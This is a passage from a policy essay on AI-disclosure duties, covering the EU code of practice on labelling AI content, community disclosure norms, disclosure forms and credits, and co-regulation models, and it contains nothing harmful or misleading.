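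The Commission has started this process with dozens of examples in its guidelines. An AI video of someone resembling a politician giving a speech is a deepfake, but an AI image of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower is not. The guidelines also discourage strategic ambiguity by requiring disclosure in some doubtful cases. A deepfake qualifies for the lighter label for artistic or satirical works only if viewers can readily see that it is art or satire. If it both informs and entertains, it needs the ordinary label. The test doesn't depend on an intention to deceive, so a company can't avoid disclosure by saying that it meant no harm.

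Vague standards still cause problems. A large broadcaster can pay lawyers to assess each video, but a small charity may label everything or stop using AI. The same video might also need a label for one audience but not another, since the Commission wants companies to consider whether children or people who know little about AI are likely to see it. American courts are particularly wary of vague laws that restrict speech, because people who can't tell what the law allows may say nothing.

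The comparison with careless driving is also weak because AI use can be harder to prove. After a crash, a court can hear witnesses and examine the damage before deciding whether the driver took reasonable care. When AI drafts an essay, there may be no evidence of it outside the author's own computer. A judge could then decide what counts as AI involvement and still be unable to establish whether it occurred.

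### Clear cases and disguised ones

AI involvement can be hard to classify when people and AI share the work, but it is clear at the extremes. If a shop's chatbot answers customers by itself under a human name, no one needs to work out what percentage of the conversation was human. If a consultant uses AI to fabricate a video of a politician taking a bribe, small doubts about which editing tools count as AI don't change how the video should be classified.

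However, people can sometimes disguise a clear case as a hard one. A website could have an employee skim hundreds of AI articles a day and call this human review. A shop could pay someone to press "send" on every chatbot reply and argue that customers were dealing with a person using a drafting tool. The Commission's rules against superficial review address the website's trick, but a regulator would have to show that the checks were superficial. The shop's trick has a practical limit, because paying people to approve every message removes much of the saving from using a chatbot.

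The strength of this reply therefore depends on how hard it is to disguise the AI's involvement. An operator can't easily use a person to disguise a chatbot that handles thousands of conversations at once, but an author can reword a few sentences of an AI-drafted essay in minutes and call it "AI-assisted".

### Putting the duty on tools

Another response is to require AI companies to mark what their tools produce, as the EU's provider duty does. A tool then needs only to distinguish between correcting a sentence and generating a new one, and the company doesn't have to judge how much of the historian's finished essay came from AI. The guidelines apply the exemption to each type of output, so a tool that can do both must mark the new text but not the minor corrections.

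Writers have less opportunity for strategic ambiguity when they don't decide whether to add the mark. The mark also doesn't depend on writers' views of their own contribution, which, in Fang and colleagues' study, differed from readers' views when the AI took the lead.

But a toolmaker doesn't know whether the historian will discard the AI's draft, rewrite most of it or publish it unchanged. A mark that survives heavy rewriting could make the AI's contribution seem larger than it was, and readers learn nothing from a mark that disappears when someone retypes the text. Duties on toolmakers are therefore more useful for showing that an image or recording came from an AI system than for showing how much credit a writer deserves.

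### Do communities avoid the problem?

Community and institutional rules use words as vague as those in disclosure laws. The Actual budgeting project asks contributors to disclose when AI generated a "significant portion" of their work, and freelancers disagreed with clients about which tasks were "minor". DeviantArt's "small, insignificant" component is no more precise than the Commission's "standard editing". If vague wording were enough to make a disclosure law unworkable, most community rules would be unworkable too.

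Communities don't have better evidence. Moderators rely on hunches and imperfect detectors, and the Linux kernel's developers couldn't tell how many contributors had left out the "Assisted-by" tag.

The main advantage of community rules over laws is that mistakes usually do less harm and are easier to correct. A software maintainer who is unsure about a patch can ask the contributor how they made it, and at worst will reject a good patch. A wrong decision under the EU's AI Act could cost a large company millions of euros in fines. A group with a shared purpose can also choose a threshold to suit it, as r/WritingPrompts did when it banned AI so that its members would practise writing. Legislators set a threshold for everyone, so they can't rely on a shared purpose.

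### Which duties survive?

The ambiguity of AI involvement is a strong argument against a universal disclosure rule and against any law requiring individuals to disclose "significant" AI help with ordinary writing or code. People disagree about which intermediate levels of help count, readers can't check how AI was used, and writers have reasons not to disclose it even when they judge their own contribution accurately. Replacing "significant" with "any" would settle part of the disagreement, but readers still couldn't check whether AI was used. A threshold such as 30% of the words would look more precise but would miss an argument that AI produced and a person put into their own words.

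The ambiguity objection is weak against a duty to identify chatbots, label professional deepfakes or mark the output of AI tools. Most of these cases are clear, and the duty falls on companies and professionals whose products or records a regulator can examine. The objection is also weak against AB 1651, despite the bill's loose definition, because the State Bar can track how it makes its own exams.

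The EU's rule on public-interest text works well against a website that publishes AI articles with no named editor. Unless regulators are willing to ask for records, it is less effective against a publisher that names an editor but exaggerates how carefully that person checks the articles.

Even where the argument succeeds, it shows only that law alone can't secure disclosure. Tax law alone doesn't make everyone declare what they earn, and cash payments are especially easy to hide. Governments still tax income, and they rely heavily on employers to report wages because employers have records and less reason to lie. Disclosure laws can likewise put duties on whoever knows what the AI did and can show evidence of it. For the historian's essay, that may be the toolmaker or the magazine, but rarely the reader. A law that relies on the historian's own account depends mostly on the historian being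 honest.

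## How can law and platforms support community norms?

A magazine, forum or software project can do more than the law to encourage honesty about AI help, because it deals with the same people repeatedly and can reject their work. Governments and platforms might therefore achieve more by helping such groups make and enforce their own rules than by replacing those rules. Arif Khan, Hall and Hou (2024), in *Community Norms as Self-Regulation of Generative AI in Creative Industries*, go further and argue that creative fields should rely on community-driven self-regulation. But communities can neglect outsiders and have little power over people who don't value membership, so some duties have to come from outside the community.

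### Nested rules and responsive regulation

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied groups that had managed shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems, some for centuries. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she found that in the groups that lasted, users generally helped write the rules, and outside authorities let them. Larger systems arranged their rules in layers, which she called nested enterprises. Around Valencia in Spain, the farmers on each irrigation canal elect an official to enforce that canal's rules, and these officials meet weekly as a water court, which Spanish law recognises. Ostrom considered the rules of one Nova Scotia fishing community fragile, partly because the Canadian government did not recognise them.

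For AI disclosure, nesting would mean that a software project decides what its contributors must disclose, the website hosting the project gives them a place to disclose it, and the law avoids overriding the project's choice. The comparison with fisheries works fairly well for software projects, because maintainers' time is a shared resource that careless contributors can use up. It works badly for a fake political video, because the voters who see it aren't a group that can agree on rules or exclude its maker.

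In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed that regulators begin with persuasion and escalate to warnings, fines and finally the loss of a licence only if a company refuses to cooperate. Governments can treat whole industries the same way, allowing self-regulation first and imposing stricter rules if it fails. Companies have a reason to cooperate at the start because they know tougher measures could follow.

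This approach would treat social media platforms and academic journals differently. There is a good case for a legal duty on platforms, because their voluntary labelling missed most of the posts in Indicator's first audit and deepfakes can harm people who never agreed to a platform's rules. The state has less reason to intervene in journals. Their disclosure rates were even lower, but they haven't yet tried obvious remedies such as better submission forms.

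### Marks whose meaning communities decide

Toolmakers can mark AI output and let each community decide how to treat it. A photography forum could reject a marked picture, an art site could label it, and a forum for AI art could require the mark. Communities can all use the same fact about the file without agreeing on a single threshold.

The mark needs enough detail for communities to make these choices, which the signals behind Meta's "Made with AI" label lacked. If a file recorded "object removed", for example, a photography forum could accept that retouched photo while still rejecting images that were entirely AI-generated.

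The mark also has to reach the community. *Unspectacular Feed* cites an audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) in which four platforms labelled only 61% of test posts that carried standard provenance marks, and commonly stripped the marks after upload. Platforms could help moderators a great deal just by preserving and displaying the marks.

The main objection is that a company's default can displace a community's choice. Claude Code's automatic co-author line follows some software projects' rules but breaks others'. A coding agent could avoid this by reading a project's AI policy before writing the commit message and letting the project's rule override the company's default.

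Communities shouldn't have the same control over hidden marks in realistic images and recordings as over visible labels. A forum that chooses not to display a label affects only its own readers, but deleting the mark from the file takes information away from everyone who sees the file later.

### Forms that ask for the details

People may leave things out of a disclosure because they don't know what it should contain. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* tests a web form that asks researchers how much AI helped with six activities: generating ideas, coding, analysis, drafting, making figures and tables, and editing language. It also asks about tools, safeguards and human review, then produces a statement that the researchers can edit.

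In the study, 31 academics each chose a paper they had helped to write. Each wrote a disclosure statement without help and then used the form. The researchers checked every statement for six items that publishers ask for in their policies.

| Item | Statements without the form | Statements from the form |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the AI use | 77% | 84% |
| Name of the tool | 48% | 81% |
| Version of the tool | 19% | 42% |
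| Where in the paper AI helped | 16% | 81% |
| Authors' responsibility for the content | 16% | 81% |
| How much AI did | 13% | 74% |

The average statement included 1.90 items when participants wrote unaided and 4.42 with the form. Participants had read a definition that mentioned most of these items before writing their own statements, so telling people what to include had not been enough. One participant disclosed only grammar edits at first, but after using the form also disclosed that AI had drafted or rewritten some of the text and generated or revised several figures or tables.

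The form did not seem to make people less comfortable about disclosing. Their average comfort was 6.68 out of 10 with statements they wrote unaided and 8.00 with statements they edited after using the form, but the differences were not statistically significant. Fifteen of the 31 participants preferred their edited statement, nine preferred their unaided one, and seven preferred the form's unedited text, which one person thought sounded "like a robot".

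Everyone wrote the unaided statement first, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The form also prompts authors for the items the researchers counted. Because nobody had to submit the statements, the study can't show whether people would be as open when their reputation was at stake. The study is good evidence that a form helps willing authors remember and explain what they did, but not that it persuades unwilling authors to disclose.

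A form can also narrow people's idea of what counts as AI use. DAISY had no category for literature searches. Ten participants said they used AI to explore or summarise literature in their research generally, but only three added this to their statements. Some of the others may not have used it this way for the paper they chose, but people tend to accept the categories a form gives them. A publisher that supplies one form to hundreds of journals should therefore let each journal change the categories.

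### Credits for who did what

A credit can provide more than a statement by attaching the details to the work itself. *Unspectacular Feed* describes an experimental social media feed in which creators must name the AI technique they used. They can also explain its purpose, attach the original image and outline the parts that AI changed.

Fifteen creators each posted three images about a conflict between the United States and Iran, using notes from fictional reporters on how each image was made. They had the same information but credited the images differently. For a completely AI-generated image of an airstrike, nine chose "scene simulation", two "scene extension", two "visual enhancement", one "public-figure simulation" and one "audio cleanup", although the image had no sound. Six outlined nearly the whole image, three outlined part of it and six outlined nothing.

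A viewer who read "visual enhancement" could easily mistake the airstrike for a retouched photograph, so detailed credits need shared definitions. A community can develop them for the kind of work it handles by posting examples and correcting mistakes. This would be much harder for a legislature, whose definitions would have to cover every kind of work.

Another 15 people looked at a feed of nine posts, and 14 of them said the credits helped them decide how much to trust an image. In 26 of 135 ratings, viewers were comfortable with the disclosure but had little trust in the image's authenticity. This is sensible, because an honest account of how someone faked an image of an airstrike gives viewers no reason to believe the airstrike happened.

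Creators bear most of the burden of disclosure. Seven of the 15 found crediting time-consuming, and eight said that detailed disclosure could discourage them from using AI in future. Eleven thought the effort added credibility, but a dishonest person could gain trust by admitting to removing a small object from an image while hiding that the entire image was synthetic. Communities should therefore avoid rewarding people simply for long credits. They could require a short credit from everyone and ask for source files only when someone disputes the credit.

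### Publishing what other people do and expect

A platform could try to strengthen a disclosure norm by publishing figures on what people do or on what they think others should do. *Perceived Social Norms and Information Disclosure* (Lin, 2026) models which figures would change people's beliefs most.

In the model, people share a rough starting view of what is appropriate, and each also has a private impression of it. They combine the two, giving their private impression a weight *w* between 0 and 1:

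*own view* = (1 − *w*) × *starting view* + *w* × *private impression*

They then use their own view to estimate the average view of everyone else:

*perceived norm* = (1 − *w*) × *starting view* + *w* × *own view*

Suppose forum members rate how detailed an AI disclosure should be on a scale from 0 to 100. The starting view is 40, and *w*, the weight members give their private impressions, is one half. A member whose private impression is 80 will personally favour 60 but expect the others to favour 50 on average. Perceived norms stay closer to the starting view because people realise that others may not share their impressions.

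If the forum's survey shows a 10-point rise in members' own views, this implies that their private impressions rose by 20 points, whereas the same rise in their estimates of what the group expects implies a 40-point rise in the underlying impressions. Someone who understands this will respond more strongly to the survey of expectations. Lin also shows that a public announcement has a larger effect than a private message, because each reader knows that the others have seen it too and may change their minds.

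This result is theoretical and assumes that people reason well about each other, but experiments on silence suggest that they often don't. Lin cites some field evidence that messages can change norms. A reconciliation radio programme in Rwanda changed how people perceived social norms and influenced their cooperation. But that setting is very different from AI disclosure, so a platform should test its messages before relying on them.

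Accurate figures can also weaken a norm. If a publisher announced that hardly any papers disclosed AI writing, authors might conclude that they needn't bother. A low disclosure rate can understate support for disclosure, because people who think it is appropriate may still be put off by its drawbacks. When few people disclose, it would be better to publish what people think others should do.

Publishing what clients expect may not encourage freelancers to disclose AI use. In Hwang and colleagues' study, about a quarter of clients expected freelancers to disclose it without being asked. Publishing that figure would correct freelancers who think no client minds, but it would also show them that most clients don't expect unprompted disclosure. A platform that published only the figures favouring disclosure would be manipulating its users.

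### Legal duties where no community can set the rule

Marks, forms, credits and surveys can help a group that is able to make rules. A shop's online customers rarely meet, and the shop decides how its chatbot introduces itself. A disclosure law can protect these customers because it binds the shop and its suppliers even if those businesses don't agree to it.

The EU already leaves some matters to communities, for instance by exempting source code from marking. The Commission's guidelines are stricter about advertising, where the advertiser and the audience share no rules. According to the law firm Reed Smith, an advertiser can show a real product against an AI-generated background without a label, but an AI image that makes the product look better than it is counts as a deepfake. Companies that distribute deepfakes through partners should also take proportionate steps, such as adding contract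 terms, to keep the labels visible.

Communities such as celebrity forums can harm people outside them. Legislators should therefore ask whether the people who could be deceived or harmed have a real say in the disclosure rule, rather than whether a community exists. Reviewers of a software patch have a say, but the subject of a deepfake and the voters who see it usually don't.

### The EU code of practice

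In co-regulation, law sets a duty and industry or communities work out how to meet it. The EU's code of practice on marking and labelling is the clearest example for AI disclosure. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), six independent experts drafted it with input from more than 180 stakeholders, including AI companies, developers of marking and detection tools, academics and civil society groups. The Commission's AI Office organised the process, and the final text came out on 10 June 2026.

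*Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) divides the commitments between providers and deployers. Providers of image, audio and video generators must normally use at least two kinds of mark: digitally signed metadata and a watermark that people can't perceive. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and very short text is exempt. Providers must also offer a free way to detect their marks and must not intentionally strip existing marks from files that users put into their tools. The code encourages but does not require platforms to preserve marks.

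Deployers' labels must show the letters "AI", or an equivalent in the national language where the law requires one. People must be able to notice the label without clicking anything. Audio deepfakes need a spoken disclaimer or another recognisable sound at the start. The EU supplies free icons, including one for "AI generated" and one for "AI modified". In user tests, icons with a word such as "modified" were clearer than those without one.

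Some parts of the code resemble Ostrom's nested rules. Companies and their trade associations can write more detailed practices for their own industry, provided they publish them and stay within the code. News organisations that follow editorial standards can use their existing procedures to show that a human reviewed an AI-written article, which gives legal weight to rules that journalists developed for themselves.

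However, the code was designed for organisations. It requires a senior executive's signature, and informal groups such as a subreddit's moderators have no executives. The code therefore supports the professional norms of newspapers much more directly than the community rules of Reddit or Wikipedia. This limitation matters less because Article 50 mostly does not regulate non-professional communities.

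By 18 November 2026, 266 organisations had signed, according to the European Commission. Of these, 103 had signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers, so 56 had signed both. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the providers' section. The deployers' section had more varied signatories, including Lufthansa, advertising agencies, news websites and the National Bank of Romania.

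Signing the code changes how a company shows that it has met its duties under Article 50, but not the duties themselves. The table draws on Reed Smith and the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content*.

| | Company that signs | Company that does not sign |
|---|---|---|
| Duties under Article 50 | Apply in full | Apply in full |
| How it shows compliance | By following the code | By justifying its own measures, perhaps by comparing them with the code |
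| Attention from regulators | Mainly checks that it follows the code | Probably more requests for information |
| If it breaks the law | Following the code may reduce the fine | No such reduction |

The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, found the code adequate in July 2026, but following it doesn't conclusively prove that a company has obeyed the law. Signatories can't choose individual commitments within a section. They can withdraw, but they then lose the benefits of signing.

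This is close to what Ayres and Braithwaite recommended. Companies get an easier route if they cooperate, and regulators can still fine those that don't meet the legal duty. That is an advantage over the platforms' earlier promises, which had no comparable duty behind them. But the number of signatures doesn't measure compliance, and the duties are too new to show whether the code works.

### Lessons from South Korea

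South Korea has more experience with co-regulating online content. In 2012 the state's content regulator moved to classify more than 20 web comics as harmful to young people. Artists protested, and the regulator agreed to let the cartoonists' association help regulate web comics. The artists had a strong reason to make the arrangement work, because the alternative was direct state control.

*Collaborative Approaches to AI Governance* (Cheong, 2024) compares co-regulation of web comics with co-regulation of online news, looking at each industry's starting conditions, institutional design, leadership and how the parties worked together. Cheong concludes that successful co-regulation depends on such circumstances, and that organisers need to choose participants with their needs and motives in mind rather than involve as many people as possible. Sharing responsibility can also leave nobody clearly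 accountable.

AI labelling carries that risk. If a deepfake appears without a label, the toolmaker can blame the platform for removing the mark, the platform can blame the person who posted it, and that person can say they expected the platform to label it. A code should therefore give each task to one party and make it possible to check who failed. The EU code does this fairly well for toolmakers and deployers, but it is weak on the platforms between them, which are only encouraged to preserve marks.

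The Korean comparison is useful but limited. It covers two industries in one country, and moderating harmful content differs from disclosing AI use. A moderator can judge a violent comic by looking at it, whereas an AI-written article may look the same as a human one.

### Could large companies capture the code?

Companies know more about their own products than regulators do and have the resources to attend every meeting, and they may use these advantages to weaken a code. In March 2026, Agence Europe's *European Commission eases transparency obligations for AI model providers* reported on the second draft of the EU's code. WITNESS (2026), a human rights group that works with video, objected that this draft made the whole provenance chain optional. The group wanted the code to require companies to record the tools, models and operations behind a file, while protecting information that could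 identify people. The final code still only encourages companies to record these details.

That decision has a downside for communities, since a photography forum needs to know what AI did to a picture, not just that AI was involved. But it isn't proof of regulatory capture. Extra metadata costs money and can create privacy risks, and the drafters also had to consider small companies. Nor did all commercial interests push for weaker rules. Some participants sell marking and detection tools, so they gain when the rules require more of them.

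Some companies also have several interests at once. PPC Land points out that Google makes generative AI and runs the platforms and advertising products through which people see its output. Meta is in a similar position. *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Reinisch, 2026), which explains the company's decision, warned that a growing number of different labels could overwhelm people and make regulation more complex for providers. Meta would benefit from simpler rules, but research on mandated disclosure also suggests that people ignore notices when they see too many.

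To counter regulatory capture, Ayres and Braithwaite proposed giving public interest groups the same information as the regulator, a seat in negotiations, and the power to act against companies when the regulator doesn't. The EU process gave civil society groups a seat, and anyone can complain to a national authority. The code also gives researchers, journalists and civil society groups free, unlimited use of companies' detection tools. They can use the tools to test whether companies keep their promises, which is probably a better safeguard than another round of consultation.

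### Who does the work?

Leaving rules to communities can also leave enforcement to unpaid volunteers. Suppose a forum receives 200 posts a day and a moderator needs five minutes to check each one for AI. Checking them all would take nearly 17 hours. If a disclosure field and reliable marks settled all but 20 cases, checking the rest would take less than two hours. Moderators would still miss some AI posts, because people can evade marks.

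Volunteers may not get full access to detection tools, either. Watermarks are less reliable in plain text than in images, so Bontcheva and colleagues allow companies to restrict text detection to verified experts with a legitimate need. Their examples include journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and civil society organisations, but not forum moderators. The volunteers who run a writing forum might not qualify, even if an established body such as the Wikimedia Foundation did. The Commission could fix this by adding moderators to the examples, with a warning that a positive result isn't enough to punish someone.

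Platforms should pay for much of the rest. They earn money from communities that volunteers moderate, and they can build a disclosure field or an appeals system once for thousands of groups. But they should make these tools optional, because a support forum whose members already trust each other may not want an AI disclosure field above every post.

### The four cases under a combined scheme

A combined scheme would use law where the people affected can't set the rule, and would otherwise help communities set and run their own rules.

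| Case | Who sets the rule | Who discloses | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop's chatbot | Legislature | The maker builds in a notice, and the shop keeps it switched on | Regulator |
| Fake video of a politician | Legislature, with a code for the details | The consultant adds a label, and the toolmaker adds a hidden mark | Regulator, with help from platforms |
| AI-drafted patch | Software project | Contributor | Maintainers |
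| Polished email | Colleagues, or the employer for sensitive messages | Writer, if anyone | Colleagues, informally |

An industry code could set the wording of the chatbot's disclosure notice, but the shop shouldn't be able to opt out of showing it. Regulators can check compliance by starting a conversation with the chatbot, so enforcement takes few resources.

Labelling the fake video requires action from more people. The platform should preserve the toolmaker's mark and show viewers a label even if the consultant leaves one off. It should also apply its own labelling rule to unpaid supporters, whom the EU's AI Act exempts. A forum could go further and ban political deepfakes, but it couldn't excuse the consultant from the legal duty. If the maker is anonymous or abroad, the platform may be the only party that can act.

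Community rules are best suited to code patches. The project decides whether contributors must disclose AI help, in how much detail, and whether the information belongs in the permanent record. The hosting site supplies a disclosure field in the pull request that each project can change or remove, and coding agents follow the project's policy instead of their own defaults. Legislation can add little beyond requiring AI agents that talk to reviewers to identify themselves.

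The email needs the least intervention. If a tool automatically added "polished with AI" to every message, writers would face the disclosure penalty and most readers would learn nothing they needed to know. An employer might reasonably want managers to disclose AI help with performance reviews or dismissal letters, where staff expect personal attention. It could first survey staff anonymously and publish the results, so that the rule matches their expectations. For ordinary emails, colleagues can ask whether AI was used, and someone who lies risks losing their trust.
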